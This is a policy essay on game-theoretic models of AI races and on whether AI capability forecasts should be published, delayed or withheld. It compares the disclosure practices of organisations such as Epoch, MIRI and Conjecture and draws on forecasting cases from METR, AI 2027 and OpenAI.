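In this first model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let the weaker performer win some of the time. Their players are two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. Each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state 1 wins is

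e^(m × k1) / (e^(m × k1) + e^(m × k2)),

where k1 and k2 are the two performances, and e here is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5 percent chance of victory when m is 1, about 65 percent when m is 6, and about 95 percent when m is 30. At an m of 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the leader's strategy becomes the D/e rule again.

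Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which each state makes its best choice given what it knows, and its beliefs about what it doesn't know are consistent with how the game is played. When capabilities are unknown or private, this is a symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which both states follow the same rule for choosing a safety level based on what they know. When capabilities are public, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which neither state randomises its choice. Safety lies between 0 and 1, enmity is above 0 and at most 1, decisiveness is 0 or more, and capability is again spread evenly between 0 and µ.

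Disclosure has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because both know the laggard is unlikely to win. States that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In the researchers' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information makes the race safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the 2013 result about the dangers of public information holds only under high decisiveness.

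This is because decisiveness affects close races most. When two states are level, a state that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. If m halves, so does this gain, and both states quickly become more careful. Under private information, most of the risk comes from states that know they are weak, and they respond much more slowly to a fall in m.

High decisiveness alone doesn't make publicity much more dangerous. The 2013 formulas describe a perfectly decisive race. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they give a chance of disaster of about 49.5 percent under both private and public information. With the same enmity and µ = 3, the chance is 13 percent under private information and 27 percent under public information. An argument for secrecy based on this model therefore depends on two facts about the race, and nobody has measured either.

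The models also differ somewhat on whether a large gap makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. When competitors are moderately hostile, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, which fits the other models well. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this line of work as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A forecast that one of two bitter enemies is far ahead might then increase the danger.

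### Historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing what it really had.

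This is the most useful of their cases for the question of sensitive forecasts, because the Air Force's estimate was itself a forecast. It was secret and badly wrong, yet it still helped drive an arms race. Keeping it from the public did not help, since the people whose reactions mattered had already read it. Publishing the estimate might have drawn criticism sooner, although outsiders would have had few facts to base that criticism on.

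They use the launch of Sputnik in the same month as their example of disclosure between close rivals. The American satellite programme had been slow and repeatedly delayed. After the Soviet Union publicly showed its progress, President Eisenhower prioritised the programme, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months.

These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but they don't test the model. The researchers chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and other explanations for what happened are easy to find. Their example of a small gap with private information is South Africa's nuclear programme, which fits poorly because the two superpowers South Africa hid it from already had nuclear weapons.

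### Forecasts that change beliefs about decisiveness

States act on how decisive they believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, but suggest that people who expect fast and predictable progress probably also believe that the race is decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the United States could accurately forecast how long the remaining work would take. Its spending on the bomb rose to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944, and it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

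An AI forecast could have a similar effect without indicating which company is ahead. For example, "AGI by 2029, mainly by scaling up current methods" suggests that the path is clear and that extra effort will reliably turn into progress, which is what high decisiveness means. Readers who believe it have more reason to cut corners, whatever they think of their own position. This danger is separate from that of revealing the gap, and it applies to many more forecasts, since most give a date for the whole field.

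For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn policymakers not to give in to unfounded hype. Their example was the excitement over large language models, when the experts they cited thought transformative AI was decades away. Many forecasts have since moved much closer, which shows how hard it can be to tell hype from an early and roughly correct forecast.

### Secrecy and mutual restraint

In the models so far, each player chooses a safety level once. Companies that can watch each other over several years may be able to slow down together, and in that case secrecy has a drawback that a one-off game leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

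*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race in which two firms can see and respond to each other's actions. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can sustain mutual slowing, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, without any government involvement, because each expects its rival to speed up if it does.

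They then suppose that a firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed period, until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly speeds up now has time to build a lead before its rival notices. Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, they race even when the hidden period is very short. If it is high, they can sustain pacing however long the period lasts. In between, they can sustain pacing only if the period is no longer than some maximum.

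This is an argument against delay only when companies have agreed to slow down and rely on forecasts to find out whether a rival is cheating. If rivals had no other way to find out, a 90-day hold on a forecast about a company's internal progress would give a cheater up to 90 more days undetected. Tiered access could avoid most of this problem by letting the other parties to the agreement, or an inspector they trusted, see the forecast immediately while the public waited.

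### Labs that publish every finding

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what would happen if AI companies published all their capability research at once, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form. In the model, each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Faster research brings profits sooner and improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

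The illustrative calculation covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs each spend 50 percent of their computing power on research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, their joint payoff would be highest at a share of 0.06 percent. At that share, the period would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

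A racing lab is hard to slow down for two reasons. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because its two rivals bear the rest, and delay would set it back in the contest for the prize. Gan measures this reluctance by how much cumulative hazard, roughly the accumulated risk of catastrophe, would have to fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which just compensates for getting the profits later. The racing lab demands 0.0825. Of the difference, 0.005 comes from ignoring the danger to its rivals and 0.075 from the contest.

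Complete publication removes both parts. All the labs work from one shared frontier, so no lab can get ahead, and each has the same chance of the prize whatever it does. A lab that adds to the shared research also advances everyone's systems, including their dangers. With three labs, each lab's contribution has a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard. Because both effects shrink by the same factor, the lab weighs danger against delay as it would under the common rule. The labs therefore slow to the coordinated pace of 69 months without being ordered to.

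This conclusion needs strong assumptions:

- Every lab publishes every capability finding immediately and does no private research.
- All the labs reach the end of the period together and have equal odds of winning the prize.
- No foreign rivals use the published findings.
- Each lab keeps its safety spending fixed, at 5 percent of computing power, and never changes its research share along the way.

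Gan points out that real releases fall short of perfect publication because they come late, leave out some research, and reach foreign competitors. Even with perfect publication, the assumption of equal odds seems doubtful. Labs that share every finding still differ in how many chips and customers they have, so one of them could deploy the same discovery sooner and on a larger scale, which would restore some of the competition.

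The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend the assumed 50 percent on research. Halving that strength lowers the racing labs' chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 percent. This matches the conclusion of Emery-Xu and colleagues that more decisive races are more dangerous.

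Gan's result gives little support to publishing forecasts. Publishing a finding lets rivals catch up, but publishing a forecast that one lab is a year ahead only makes that lead better known without changing it. Gan's model also assumes that everyone already knows each competitor's position, so it can't be used to predict the effect of revealing it.

### From capabilities to forecasts

None of these researchers fitted a model to data on real disclosures, so the models can show which facts would matter but not how large the effect of a published forecast would be. The models also treat capability as either known exactly or not known at all, whereas a forecast is a noisy signal of position in the race. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain and "fuzzy" information about capability as a possible refinement but do not model it.

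Noise could weaken both effects of disclosure. If an independent forecaster estimates that one company leads by six months, give or take a year, its rivals learn little, and they may already have a better estimate from testing its products. A company has better evidence about its own progress, but it also has a motive to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did, in the hope that others will give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out such strategic disclosure, since the states in their model can't choose what to reveal.

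Even so, the models help identify which forecasts might be worth withholding. The case for withholding is strongest when a credible source predicts a close finish between hostile rivals and a narrow lead is likely to decide the outcome. It is much weaker when the forecast shows one developer far ahead, or when finishing first is worth less because customers can easily switch to whoever builds the next AI model.

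If forecasters apply this sorting case by case, they can reveal what they want to hide. For example, if they publish only when the gap is large, developers who know this policy will take silence as a sign that the race is close. A mandatory delay for every forecast of relative position, whatever it predicts, avoids this problem.

Reducing enmity would make disclosure less risky without keeping anything secret. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the companies value the chosen causes as much as their own profits, promising to give away half halves the effective enmity. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.1, enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety level would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. But the chance of disaster would still be 60 percent, so disclosing a forecast of a very close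 race would remain dangerous.

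## What do AI forecasters and developers hold back now?

Forecasters and AI developers decide for themselves what to hold back. A few organisations publicly described their rules between 2018 and 2022, and none of those rules sets a fixed delay. The rules differ in who can stop a publication and in how hard it is to release something later. Most were designed for research results, so applying them to forecasts takes some interpretation.

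### Objections before publication

Epoch AI's policy on what to publish is the most relevant, because Epoch mainly publishes data on AI trends and forecasts based on them. Epoch described the policy at its launch in 2022, when a reader asked about it. The reader worried about getting people excited about ever larger models, and had noticed that The Economist presented Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale".

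Any of Epoch's staff may object when they hear of a plan to publish a paper or blog post. The staff then discuss the objection, and Epoch doesn't publish if they conclude that the work would do more harm than good. If they can't agree, they ask trusted outsiders for advice. Epoch shares some unpublished work privately and decides case by case who receives it.

When asked how often this happened, an Epoch staff member recalled three in-depth discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. But in at least three other cases, Epoch dropped a project or removed information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic.

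These numbers come from one person's memory and cover only the first months of an organisation with seven founding members. Still, they suggest that most of the restraint came before anyone formally objected. A mandatory delay would not affect that kind of restraint, because the delay applies to finished forecasts. When researchers abandon a project early, they have nothing to release 90 days later, and outsiders never learn what they decided against.

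The same staff member thought the AI safety community had become too secretive, writing that "the pendulum has swung too far". They argued that large companies already had huge incentives to invest in AI, so talk about scaling was unlikely to persuade them to invest much more. They also thought people worried about AI would benefit from the best guesses of those who study it most closely. In their view, Epoch still had a responsibility to consider how its work might cause harm, but on balance they wanted more openness.

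Events since 2022 don't settle whether this was right. Investment in AI has grown enormously, which one would expect whether the incentives were already strong or publicity about scaling helped to attract the money.

Epoch does not appear to have published a later version of the policy, so it is unclear whether the 2022 procedure still applies.

### Limits on how a forecast spreads

Some forecasters have restricted how people share a forecast for reasons unrelated to harm. The best-known case is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which estimated when "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, would arrive. Cotra put the draft in an online folder that anyone could open, but asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting the main graphs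 on Facebook or Twitter (Cotra, 2020, *Draft report on AI timelines*).

Her reasons were that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and that the report might contain errors. Neither reason concerns racing or misuse, so the case is a poor precedent for restricting the spread of a dangerous forecast. It is closer to an ordinary request not to quote a working paper.

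The request had a visible but limited effect. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, left out the graphs because they were still changing and were easy to share in the way Cotra wanted to avoid. But his summary gave the model's median date of 2052, which is even easier to pass on than a graph. Cotra had rounded that date to 2050 after considering factors outside the model. Another reader asked whether posting the report on a public forum contradicted the request.

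The folder was open, so readers could still examine the draft closely. One rebuilt part of the model in another program. Others challenged its assumptions about the human brain and the future cost of computing, and Cotra answered many of the readers. She set no date for lifting the request, and told one reader that a more official release could take a long time because she was prioritising other projects.

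Forecasting tournaments can impose stricter confidentiality for a different reason. In 2022, the University of Pennsylvania ran a tournament that combined forecasting and persuasion on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. One participant, when asked for the probability that biological risks would cause human extinction by 2045, declined to share any forecasts or reasoning "to maintain experimental conditions".

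The organisers presumably wanted to measure how participants changed their minds in response to each other, which is hard if they also debate their forecasts elsewhere. This rule covers both harmless and dangerous forecasts, and the reason for it largely disappears once the experiment ends. The participant still said that the probability was "substantially higher" than 1 in 10,000.

The same conversation included an example of restraint that was protective. The participant said that information hazards prevent much open discussion of biological scenarios, but agreed that people should still estimate and communicate the overall risk. Publishing the overall estimate without the scenarios is a form of tiered access. It works better for biological weapons than for AI timelines, where the headline number may cause most of the harm.

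### Organisations that start from secrecy

Epoch publishes its work unless somebody objects. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, adopted the opposite default. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

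Soares mainly worried that a better theory of how to build safe AI might also help people build more capable AI. Probability theory, for example, was central to discovering the methods that can identify a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so alone. Because it is very hard to predict which other ideas an insight will lead to, he wanted caution and "potentially very long delays" before release, but he did not specify how long.

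A second reason was psychological. Researchers said they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out if sharing them would be dangerous. MIRI tried retreats where everyone understood that the discussion would stay private, and found that people thought more freely and their brainstorming went further. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, even though MIRI would get less outside feedback and fewer new recruits and donations.

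The only evidence for that speed-up is reports from people who were already inclined to try secrecy. By December 2020, Soares had concluded that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. This doesn't show that the policy was a mistake, because plenty of ambitious research done openly also fails. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's step was useful, if only because others would see the consequences. But MIRI does not appear to have published a comparison of its work before and after the change, so others have learned less from it than Clark hoped.

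The expected difficulty with donors did come up later. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader complained that donors could not judge the organisation without a list of its outputs and budgets. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much work it had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee wrote that MIRI had adopted its closed-by-default stance "years ago" because of that fear, but had other reasons for not publishing complete lists. The reply did not make clear whether the stance still applied. Even if it does, it probably covers a smaller share of MIRI's work, because MIRI moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication in 2023.

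MIRI's 2018 policy also did not stop it from publishing a forecast. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI, and it published the median answer (9 years) and the mean (14.6 years). The policy targeted insights that might help someone build AI, rather than dates.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) turns a similar default into a detailed procedure ("infohazard" is short for information hazard). Every project is classed as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only members of specified groups, such as the staff of another research organisation, may know about a private one. Anyone may know about a public project. Each secret or private project has a written list of the people or groups with access. The company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, acts as coordinator and has access to every project.

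At Conjecture, making a project secret is much easier than releasing it. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. All members of a secret project and the coordinator must agree before it can become private. Publishing a private project requires the agreement of all its members and a "strong majority" of trusted advisers outside the company. Conjecture was considering several well-known AI safety researchers as advisers, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

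Groups are kept small partly because each added member makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, and their behaviour is independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. For the five reviewers in the earlier example of a quarantine, it is 77 percent. Conjecture's staff also noted that it is easier to keep a secret for one month than for ten years, which is a good argument for a time limit, but they did not adopt one. They planned to review the policy and the access lists every quarter, but nobody had to reconsider then whether an old secret could be published.

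Conjecture's policy covers information that could directly speed up work on AGI, but not information that would merely embarrass the company. Examples include code and techniques for training networks faster. Another is revealing that Conjecture is interested in a technique that is already public, because this would attract attention to it. The policy would probably cover a forecast that cites an unpublished training method, but not one that gives only a date.

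Conjecture's staff were also supposed to share information about secret and private projects in conversation and keep it out of writing where possible. This reduces leaks, but a forecast that exists only in conversation is hard to score later.

A later copy of the policy, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), was still on the company's website in December 2024. It keeps the main rules but no longer lists possible outside advisers. It is unclear whether Conjecture still follows the policy in 2026.

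### Organisations without a public policy

As of October 2026, several of the best-known sources of AI forecasts do not appear to have published any rule about withholding or delaying them. These include METR, the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and surveys experts. They may publish everything, decide informally or have private rules. Outsiders can't tell which from the published work, because it doesn't show whether a missing forecast was withheld or never made.

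The leading AI developers don't appear to have published such rules either. In its Charter, as quoted by Axios in 2018, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but it gave no procedure for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has gone further for test results. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out how widely to share different kinds of findings about biological risk, but the tiers don't cover forecasts.

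The lack of a public policy is weak evidence of how much developers withhold, since ordinary confidentiality already covers their internal predictions. A company that keeps a prediction private may be worried about a race, protecting its lead, or both, and outsiders usually can't tell which. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests that a company's ethics board could review particular publications or commission an outside review. That would give someone other than the company's managers a chance to examine the reasons for withholding. The proposal concerns research findings and model releases rather than forecasts.

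AI safety researchers have complained about this lack of shared rules for years. Kosoy (2020) wrote in *Needed* that organisations might have internal policies on dangerous results but did not seem to share or coordinate them. She wanted AI safety researchers to debate publicly what to publish, whom to consult and what to do with results that should stay private. Conjecture gave similar reasons when it published its policy in 2022. It hoped others would hold it to the policy, and that organisations with compatible rules could trust each other with sensitive work.

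The discussion of Kosoy's post raised one reason to keep such a policy private. To judge how dangerous a result is, reviewers need some idea of which ingredients are still missing from very capable AI. Publishing guidelines that list those ingredients would tell everyone what to look for, but keeping the guidelines secret would prevent other researchers from criticising or adopting them. An organisation could avoid most of this problem by publishing its procedure and keeping only the list of sensitive topics private. Epoch's account, for instance, explains who may object and what happens next without naming any topic.

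Another researcher told Kosoy it was unwise for AI safety specialists to decide among themselves what to keep from everyone else, since the decision would affect the whole field. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own work and for like-minded colleagues. The wider AI community was the audience from which she wanted to withhold dangerous results, so she had little interest in its views on the guidelines. Her position is reasonable for someone deciding what to do with her own ideas, but it would be harder to defend in a compulsory rule, which would also bind people who reject its assumptions about risk.

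After the question about Epoch's record, one participant objected that people shouldn't ask organisations whether they have secret projects, because the organisations might have to lie, but later withdrew the objection as overthinking. Conjecture had a better answer than not asking, which it called "meta-honesty". Staff don't volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they say they follow a policy of withholding some information and explain why.

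### Triggers, decisions, time limits and appeals

The table compares the five publicly described arrangements. "None stated" means the description doesn't mention one, although the organisation may have had an informal practice.

| Arrangement | What triggers review | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2022 | An objection by any staff member to a planned publication | The staff, with advice from trusted outsiders if they disagree | None stated | None stated |
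| Cotra's draft, 2020 | No review; the author asked readers to limit sharing | Each reader | None stated | Not applicable |
| MIRI, 2018 | A proposal to release a result, since most stay internal by default | Not stated | None; possibly "very long delays" | None stated |
| Conjecture, 2022 | The start of any project, or a proposal to change its level | To publish: every project member and a strong majority of outside advisers | None stated | None stated |
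| University of Pennsylvania tournament, 2022 | Taking part in the tournament | The organisers | Presumably the end of the experiment | None stated |

None of these arrangements sets a fixed delay. The tournament comes closest, because an experiment eventually ends, but it withheld information to protect the experiment. None of them releases information by default either, so a forgotten result at MIRI or Conjecture stays secret.

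The more people who must agree to publish, the more likely a harmless project is to be withheld. Suppose six people work on such a project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous to publish. If every member must agree, as at Conjecture, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will block publication (1 − 0.9⁶). At Epoch, the same mistaken objection would only start a discussion, in which the others could persuade the objector. The opposite error is more likely at Epoch, where a dangerous forecast is published if nobody notices a problem. Which procedure is better depends on whether wrongly publishing is much worse than wrongly withholding, and for most forecasts it probably isn't.

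Consulting colleagues reduces the risk that the least cautious person in a group will publish on their own. But as a participant in the discussion of Kosoy's post pointed out, it does not restrain the least cautious organisation.

The lack of a stated way to appeal a decision to withhold a forecast mainly affects people inside these organisations. A researcher whose forecast Conjecture refuses to release has no stated way to appeal, and the company asks its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders with a good reason to see a withheld forecast, such as a government office or a rival forecaster, have even less recourse because they would first have to learn that it exists. Ideally, even Conjecture's own staff were not to know how many secret projects the company had unless they needed to.

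## What is lost when AI forecasts are withheld?

Withholding a forecast keeps it from people who could have used it well, as well as from rivals and speculators. Outsiders cannot check it for mistakes or judge the forecaster's record. Governments, schools and employers get less warning, and companies that might agree to slow down have fewer shared facts to work from. The few people who have read the forecast know more than everyone else about what may be coming. Supporters of secrecy reply that trusted reviewers can check a forecast privately and that officials can read it in confidence, but these measures address some of the losses much better than others.

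### Finding mistakes

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. The model forecast when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, only much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's time-horizon trend. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, under the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, this version gave a median date of August 2027 and about a 55 percent chance of arrival by the end of that year.

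The group had offered to pay critics who found problems. That June, a physicist who writes under the name titotal posted a long critique. When titotal ran the model on past dates, it gave implausible figures for how much AI had already been speeding up AI research, mainly because of a bug in the code that calculated this speed-up. Fixing the bug alone moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later, to about May 2028. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, reported other problems too. Correcting all of them, along with a few small ones the group found itself, moved the median to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 to about 30 percent.

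The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 but rejected most of titotal's criticisms. One important disagreement was whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The model gave this possibility a weight of 45 percent, which titotal considered too high. The group admitted that its reasoning had been underdeveloped but, after further thought, concluded that 45 percent had been too low. Titotal also objected to people basing life decisions on a model with so little support, and the group replied that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone. The 27-month shift supports both sides, because it shows that the original date was fragile and that a flawed model improved because the group published it.

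The case also offers some support for holding forecasts back. Until the bug was corrected, readers of a popular scenario had a date more than two years earlier than the model would have given without it, and a date that is too early is the kind of error most likely to encourage racing. If a month of private review had caught the bug, the delay would have been well worth it.

Private reviewers might easily have missed the problems that titotal found in the published code. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had also experimented with the code and turned off faster-than-exponential growth because it looked suspicious, but did not notice many of those problems. If each competent reader independently had a 5 percent chance of finding a particular bug, the chance that at least one would find it would be 23 percent with five private reviewers and 99 percent with 100 public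 readers.

METR's correction of March 2026 is better evidence for private review. METR assumes that a system's chance of completing a task is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the system's 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the system's results on about 230 tasks. But its fitting procedure also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest systems succeed on most of METR's tasks, so their curves cross 50 percent near the top of the range, where there are few tasks to constrain them. A shallower curve crosses later and gives a longer horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

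METR's own staff probably found the mistake. METR lists the correction among its own work in its *Progress Report* (2026) and credits no outsider in the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The forum user tdko wrote that METR had "discovered an issue" and that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 14.5 hours to 12. This account is secondhand, but nothing contradicts it. METR's analysis code was public, and the penalty seems to have been in the method since METR introduced it in March 2025, so insiders can catch errors that the public misses.

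Outsiders have still found weaknesses in METR's estimates that matter more than the penalty did. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published task data to show that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which leading systems advanced during 2025. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth curves fit the public data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Under steady exponential growth, the 95 percent range for when AI systems would reach a time horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033. Under one form of accelerating growth, it was July 2028 to March 2032.

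In the same reanalysis, the critic claimed that METR's horizons for 80 percent success were about ten times too long. METR staff disputed this in the comments, and a statistician who works with METR reported that his own model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. The critic then withdrew a statement about what METR's method measured. Publishing the data therefore allowed METR and its critic to correct each other.

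METR keeps most of its tasks private because a developer could train a model on public ones. Excluding the public tasks would reduce its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Forecasters could similarly publish their method and code and restrict only the most sensitive inputs.

A 90-day delay does much less harm than permanent secrecy because it only postpones outside criticism. But the officials and executives who read the forecast during those 90 days may act on the uncorrected version. The US Air Force's secret missile estimate caused harm because officials acted on it without outside correction.

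### A public record of who predicted well

In January 2026, a METR employee publicly forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that any AI system would have by the end of the year. The median guess was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but the employee guessed higher in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. Within about two months of the forecast, the employee had published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

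This forecaster deliberately guessed above the trend, and within weeks the guess looked too low. Anyone who follows the forecaster now knows this and can adjust for it when reading the next forecast. If the forecast had stayed private, only its author would have learned from it. Because it is public, readers can also see that it may be impossible to score. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

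An organisation can score withheld forecasts internally, which helps it learn whose judgement to trust. Outsiders can't tell a good forecaster from one who reveals only successes. A company that makes ten private predictions and later announces only the four that came true will look much more skilled than it is. Sealed forecasts could fix most of this problem if the company had to open all of them.

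### Time to prepare

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues for giving governments and the public notice before a major training run begins. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did so, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to share more detailed information privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

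A notice could include the dates of the training run, the computing power it will use, a description of the data, and the capabilities the company expects. It could also state whether the model might approach one of the company's own risk thresholds, and who will test it. Governments used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's announcement, when they could only react. Belfield worries that such surprises can lead to clumsy overreaction as well as delay. With notice, evaluators could reserve staff for the weeks when training ends, cybersecurity agencies could prepare for new kinds of attack, and schools and retraining programmes could plan.

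Outsiders can also check the parts of a notice against each other. A model's expected capability should be roughly in proportion to its computing power, the size of its dataset and the length of training. If a company planned to use ten times as much computing power as before but predicted no new capabilities, officials would have reason to ask why.

Belfield argues that a notice would take little work to produce, because a company planning such an expensive project already has the information. A harder objection is that competitors could use the expected dates and capabilities to adjust their own plans. Belfield doesn't settle how to weigh this risk against the public benefit of disclosing each item, but would give sensitive details only to governments.

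Confidential briefings would preserve much of the benefit of forecasts for cybersecurity agencies and government testers. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would create one confidential channel. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, explains that the bill would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential reports summarising the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

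But a briefing is useful only if the recipients can understand and act on it. Fist and colleagues think the US government lacks well-resourced institutions that could keep up with AI companies as those companies automate their own research. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and they cite an earlier proposal for a staff of 184.

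Confidentiality also prevents officials from passing the warning on. A labour ministry might learn in confidence that a model due in six months may replace many junior programmers. It couldn't tell colleges to change their courses without revealing why, and it would struggle to justify any expensive public measure. Delaying publication of the forecast by 90 days would use up half of the six months' warning, and delaying it by six months would use up all of it.

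### Agreeing on shared limits

The clearest case of a company deciding that openness was worth the risk came in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone, along with a forecast based on it. OpenAI had used this measure for years to track its progress.

The measure is called perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI reported its logarithm. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent on average (using the geometric mean). At 0.76, that probability is about 47 percent. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code. Pachocki linked the scores to these capabilities:

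| Log-perplexity | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind (a forecast) |

Pachocki had watched the model at 0.76 solve one long-standing mathematical problem after another. He thought something similar could happen in deep learning research, and that "as soon as 2027" AI might produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession. He expected AI to speed up alignment and monitoring work too, but probably not enough to make it safe to pursue pretraining advances at full speed.

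This forecast is sensitive by almost any standard because it came from a leading developer, relied on private data, and predicted rapid progress within about a year. Pachocki conceded that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he published them because he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

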